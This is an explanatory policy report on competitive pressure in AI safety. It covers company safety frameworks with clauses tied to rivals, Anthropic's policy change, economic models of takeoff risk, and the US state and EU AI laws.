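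The researchers then looked for other patterns and found, most clearly, that players had about twice the odds of choosing the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind was associated with odds of an unsafe choice roughly a third higher. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when players' first choices were left out. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

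The experiment suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even for small sums. It cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. Players also bore all the risk themselves, so the game leaves out harm to others, which is the most worrying part of an AI race. Unlike the players, companies have boards, lawyers and reputations to protect, and they usually know much less about what their rivals are doing than the players did.

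### How large could the effect be?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies during a "takeoff", the period from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A slower takeoff leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain, but a company that reaches the end of the takeoff early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

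| Case in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

The common limit would serve the companies' joint interests, ignoring losses to anyone else. A racing company goes faster because it considers only a third of the danger its speed adds, and because speed improves its chance of winning the prize. It will accept another month's delay only if that removes at least 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together.

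These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly the prize attracts companies so that they would race at that speed. The model therefore assumes rather than shows that companies race this hard, and estimates how much they could gain by slowing down together if they did. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the common limit lowers that chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no prize of the kind Gan models can explain the assumed speed.

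Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common limit does. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common limit, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. More safety work also reduces the risk less than it otherwise would, because companies respond by developing AI faster. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it to have little effect on their speed.

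### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

Most leading AI companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and which safeguards it then requires. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined thirteen of these frameworks. At least six let the company consider competitors' models when it judges its own risk: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

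OpenAI's clause was among the most explicit. It allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Amazon's and Microsoft's wording was vaguer and might not have been about rivals' safeguards.

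Such clauses rest on the argument that strict safeguards on one model protect nobody if a terrorist can already get help from another model of equal ability. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the laxer model and can easily switch to it, and if using both models together offers no advantage. The argument fails for accidents such as bad medical advice, because more people come to harm when more people use an unsafe system. It also fails for loss of control, because if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model nearly doubles the danger.

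Companies can also misjudge their rivals. They often struggle to tell how capable their own models are, and they know less about a competitor's models, whose safeguards may be partly secret. Overestimating or underestimating a rival could lead a company to drop protections that were still somewhat useful.

Standards could fall even if the judgements are accurate, because the least careful developer would set the baseline for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this decline but doesn't set a fixed minimum. If the least careful developer lowers its standards again, OpenAI may be able to lower its own too, subject to its test of overall risk.

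### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two commitments to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety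 measures match theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, although the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness. No single company could achieve some of the security Anthropic had envisaged. Most relevant to a race, Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic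 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowers the risk only a little, which supports part of this argument. Anthropic fears that a pause would make the world less safe. That would require the company that pauses to be safer than those that overtake it, or its safety research to matter to everyone. The three companies in the model are equally dangerous, so the model cannot test that claim.

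Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strict safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, it promises less and will do more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted this approach, all of them could stay lax while waiting for evidence that the others were strict. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether its conditions are met.

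Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they came to view the change fairly favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions always allowed for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments, but admits that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding.

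Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), that they had spent years stalling regulation that could have turned their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, a company that cites competition as its reason for retreating from those promises is partly responsible for that competitive pressure.

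### Weak safety, falling safety and the role of rivals

In a race to the bottom, competition causes companies to lower their safety standards. Weak safety alone doesn't show that standards have fallen or that competition is the cause, though people often treat it as proof of a race. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is mainly evidence of weak safety. Seven outside experts graded nine companies against absolute standards, using 37 indicators and evidence up to early June 2026.

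| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Grades fell in 2026 for four of the eight companies that had an earlier grade, stayed the same for three and rose for Meta. This is some evidence of decline, but the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades. Changes in companies' promises are easier to establish because anyone can compare the old and new texts. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some of them cited conditions tied to competitors.

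Rivals caused a decline only if the company would otherwise have kept its standard. Anthropic's own explanation is the most direct evidence that it would have, but it deserves some caution because competition is also a convenient excuse for dropping a burdensome promise. Anthropic also weakened a promise about future safeguards while leaving its existing safeguards in place. The case is therefore better evidence that competition lowered a commitment than that it has made Anthropic's current models less safe.

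Competition alone cannot explain why safety grades within the same industry range from C+ to F. Management, national rules and a company's resources presumably matter too. Researchers also have much less to study than they do for company tax, because the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023 and only a dozen or so companies have one.

### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer can get others to improve their safety practices. It hoped that publishing its safety framework would give competitors a reason to strengthen their safeguards, and that these practices would become industry standards or law. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies later added filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. By Williams and Freund's count, eleven other companies have since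 adopted frameworks, and lawmakers have drawn on the frameworks.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect it if something goes wrong. Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, although it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

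The timing fits Anthropic's account, but publishing a framework takes little effort, and Anthropic itself describes the cost of its present safeguards as reasonable. It retreated from the stricter measures that it thought it could not sustain alone. Exceptions based on rivals' conduct also spread after Anthropic adopted one. Anthropic had a narrow emergency clause in 2023 and broadened it in October 2024. Google DeepMind added its own version in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. Any inference from the timing that competitors copied Anthropic's safeguards would also apply to these exceptions.

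A dispute with the American military in early 2026 shows that an AI company can lose business by restricting how its models are used, but also gain public favour, at least for a while. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios also reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

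On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Pausing risks losing customers to rivals, so a company that cared only about beating them would be unlikely to do it.

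However, the pause covers only release, so development can continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, quotes him in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. In Gan's model, too, the danger depends on how fast companies do research, and a company can continue research at the same pace while holding back a finished AI model.

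## Competition among governments over AI rules

A government might weaken its AI rules to attract and keep companies, or to avoid falling behind a rival country. The first reason applies only if companies can move. But a government worried about a rival may relax its rules even if every company stays, because it thinks strict rules will slow its own developers while foreign ones go ahead.

OpenAI has appealed to governments' fears of losing AI companies and of falling behind rival countries. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but within days he said it had no plans to go. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. By March 2025 it was warning the Trump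 administration of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

### Two conclusions from one table

In the two-state example, each state scores 10 if both keep strict rules and 6 if both relax them, while a state that stays strict alone scores 5. People who accept these scores can still disagree about what to do, because they may disagree about whether every government can be held to a common minimum. A minimum that binds all of them would let each score 10. But if one important rival will never accept it, the others score 5 by staying strict and 6 by relaxing their rules, so they do better to relax them.

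The case for lax rules is strongest when harm crosses borders. A country that slows its own developers remains exposed to dangerous models built elsewhere and loses influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told a House subcommittee that America's lead was uncertain because its adversaries "bend their laws" to get ahead, and that state laws could stall American developers.

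Abiri calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and questions whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters want. Supporters assume that speed produces a lasting lead, but Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. They also assume that rules slow innovation, whereas Abiri argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty about liability. Finally, they assume that a country is safer if it wins the race. In Abiri's view, lax rules expose that country to cyberattacks and disinformation now, later to bioweapons that are easier to make, and eventually to systems nobody can control.

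The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI were speeding up AI research during that time. On innovation, Abiri acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that holds back a new model. The point about security is more persuasive, because a country that relaxes its rules suffers some of the harm itself, whether or not its rivals behave well.

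If Abiri is right about all three, a country benefits from strict rules whatever other countries do, as in the earlier example where the harm was 6 and all of it fell at home. The country could then act without waiting for a treaty, though it would still need one to protect itself from harm that starts abroad.

### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes its rival is racing will decide it has no time for caution. The rival then sees it speed up and draws the same conclusion. Talk of a race also makes it harder to discuss risks openly or cooperate on them, so Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended presenting AI as a shared project.

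The original two-state table cannot show this effect, because in it a state gains by relaxing its rule whatever it believes about its neighbour. Suppose instead that a state which relaxes alone scores 9 rather than 11, perhaps because fewer firms would move. It now does best by matching its neighbour, since staying strict scores 10 rather than 9 if the neighbour is strict, and relaxing scores 6 rather than 5 if the neighbour is lax.

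The outcome now depends on what each state believes the other will do. If a state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its neighbour will relax its rules, its expected payoff is 8 from staying strict and 7.8 from relaxing, so it stays strict. If a speech leads it to think the chance is 60 per cent, the expected payoffs become 7 from staying strict and 7.2 from relaxing, so it relaxes. Only its opinion of the neighbour has changed, but the neighbour now has a reason to relax too.

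Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The warnings helped win support for a larger arsenal, but by 1961 satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead.

Whether AI is like this depends on what China would do if the United States held back, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows that with much confidence. Talk of a race can also start a real one that better information no longer stops. Once both countries have spent heavily and changed their laws, each can justify racing by what the other has done rather than what it has said.

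### Three state laws

American states are a good place to look for a race to the bottom, because companies can move among them easily and no state can shut out another's firms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, and the state passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

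| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
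| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws cover "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Each law requires incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to be reported within 24 hours.

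New York and Illinois copied most of California's AI law and set a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. Illinois also added an audit requirement. In a race to the bottom, both states would have undercut California. New York's law does protect whistleblowers less than California's, because legislators removed protections that were in an early version of the bill. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Illinois's law as part of a push for a national framework led by the states.

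The history of the bills looks less like a race to the top, since the strictest proposals failed and the ones that became law resembled what companies already did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. None of the three laws includes either requirement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills shifted from liability to transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that lawmakers in California and New York wrote outside evaluations into their bills, then removed them amid industry opposition.

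Industry opposition alone does not show that states are competing, since a company may fight a costly rule without considering leaving. But *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report by Levy (2026), describes governors who vetoed or derailed broader bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry's development. This could be regulatory chill. It may also matter that California, home to most leading American developers, dropped compulsory audits, while Illinois, which has far fewer developers to lose, adopted them. However, New York also dropped the audits, and three states are too few to settle the question.

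Milder laws are also not necessarily worse. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that SB 53 produces evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use to write better rules later, but that it should not be the final legislation on the subject.

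A more basic weakness is that the laws may reach few models. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models had passed 10²⁶ calculations by May 2026. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for its strictest model rules, and 10²⁶.

### States with lighter rules

Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening its own AI law. Its 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

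Competition from other states was at most one of several pressures on the original law. Polis had signed it with reservations about its effect on the industry, which fits the theory of a race. But Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department had also sued over the law, and local businesses had complained about its cost.

Other states have advertised lighter rules from the start. Utah offers companies temporary relief from some regulations while they test AI products. Montana passed a "Right to Compute Act" in 2025 that limits the state's power to restrict private computing. Texas considered a broad law like Colorado's but enacted a much narrower one. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* notes that several state efforts appear to follow a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts bills for conservative state legislators.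 States that share a template may adopt similar light rules because their lawmakers hold similar views, even if none is trying to lure companies from another.

State regulation of AI grew in 2026. Even the technology industry's trade association found this, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

### When moving is an escape

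No leading AI developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. This is weak evidence about whether SB 1047 would have driven companies away, since SB 53 requires much less of them. But moving their headquarters out of the state would not have exempted them from the earlier bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, pointed out in 2024 that SB 1047 applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were based. Illinois's law likewise applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, even in part, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas would also have to stop serving Illinois to avoid the law.

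Developers can more easily avoid a rule by moving if it depends on where a model is trained. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures. Getty dropped the training claim during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. A limit on how much computing power a developer may use for research would have the same weakness if it applied only to data centres within one state. Developers can already rent computing power far from their offices, and many states offer tax breaks to attract data centres.

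A government can make access to its market depend on how a company trained its model, even if the training took place in another country. The EU's AI Act does this for copyright. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the act's preamble extends that expectation to training done outside the EU. Compliance with such a rule is hard to check, as it is with a ban on goods made with forced labour.

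Rules on the sale of AI models have two further gaps. They do not cover models that a company uses only internally, even though these models could help with dangerous research or escape the company's control. California, New York and Illinois partly address this by covering developers' internal use as well as sales. Sales rules also do little to control a model whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), since anyone can download a copy from abroad.

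### Preemption

Many of the AI industry's allies want preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. If strict states were losing companies to lax ones, the industry could wait for the strict states to relax their rules. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country. They fear the California effect, in which a large state's strict rules spread beyond its borders, rather than a race to the bottom.

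Supporters of preemption also argue that complying with many different laws is costly. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). State laws on frontier models are fairly similar so far. Latham & Watkins expect developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. A memo from the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group, finds a growing consensus in state AI laws generally. The argument about cost would be stronger if more states added their own requirements, as Illinois did.

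Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

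In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which came closer to a compromise. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft would adopt much of the states' framework and add audits every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. In return, states could not regulate AI model development for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override all three frontier laws.

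According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan attributed her support partly to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Demonstrations of danger can therefore push federal policy towards stricter rules, alongside the influence of fear of falling behind China.

The remaining dispute is whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor would stop states from undercutting one another and let Illinois keep its audits. Setting a federal minimum is the usual remedy for a race to the bottom, and is close to what Cary wanted for company law. If Congress instead set a ceiling and made it too low, states couldn't fix the mistake by passing stricter rules. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But on November 19, 2026, Trahan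 proposed turning it into a floor, which would preserve more protective state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

### Europe's delay

The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act, which at first sight looks like part of a race among countries. The act has been taking effect in stages since 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked to delay the rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. By spring 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states had backed those dates. The Commission also proposed lighter paperwork for medium-sized companies and a weaker duty to train staff who use AI.

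The Commission's main reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed their deadline in 2025 for the technical standards, which turn a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into tests that a company can carry out. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. The Commission also wanted to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in an influential 2024 report that heavy regulation was one reason Europe was falling behind America and China in technology.

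The missing standards explain fairly well why these rules were delayed. The rules for general-purpose models, which most directly affect competition at the frontier, do not depend on those standards in the same way, and they took effect on schedule in August 2025. If the EU had mainly wanted to help its developers catch up with American ones, it would have had good reason to delay the general-purpose model rules first.

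Concern about cost and competitiveness is a better explanation for the lighter paperwork, which late standards do not explain. It probably also played some part in the Commission's decision in February 2025 to withdraw a bill that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission said it withdrew the bill because agreement was unlikely, and late standards had nothing to do with that decision. In July 2025, dozens of European companies also asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed its delay four months later.

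Abiri notes that the Trump administration pressed allies to deregulate. A government that cuts its rules under pressure from a more powerful one is responding to a threat rather than trying to win business. Relocation also explains little, because companies that sell in the EU must follow the AI Act wherever they are based. Even after the delay, the EU regulates more models and a wider range of harms than any American state's frontier law does.

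### Do strict rules spread?

CSIS doubts that the EU exported its strict AI rules to the United States through the market. It suggests that the laws are similar because many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners advised lawmakers in both places. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations came from an order President Biden issued in 2023.

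Companies have a practical reason to follow the same safety procedures everywhere. Training and testing a large model is expensive, and a developer that has tested its model for California does not need to repeat the work for Ohio. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a national standard in practice. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as a route to a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's support makes sense if it expects to meet these rules anyway and wants its competitors to have to meet them too.

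This evidence mostly shows what lawyers and companies expect. To show that a law changed safety practices elsewhere, researchers would need to find a test or safeguard that a developer added because of the California or EU law and then used in places that did not require it. Published safety frameworks are weak evidence of this, because several companies had them before either law applied.

Companies can also keep a strict rule from spreading by changing or withholding products only where the rule applies. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Switching off an AI product or feature in one region is much cheaper than building a second version of a car, so rules on particular uses of AI are less likely to spread than rules on how a developer tests the underlying model.
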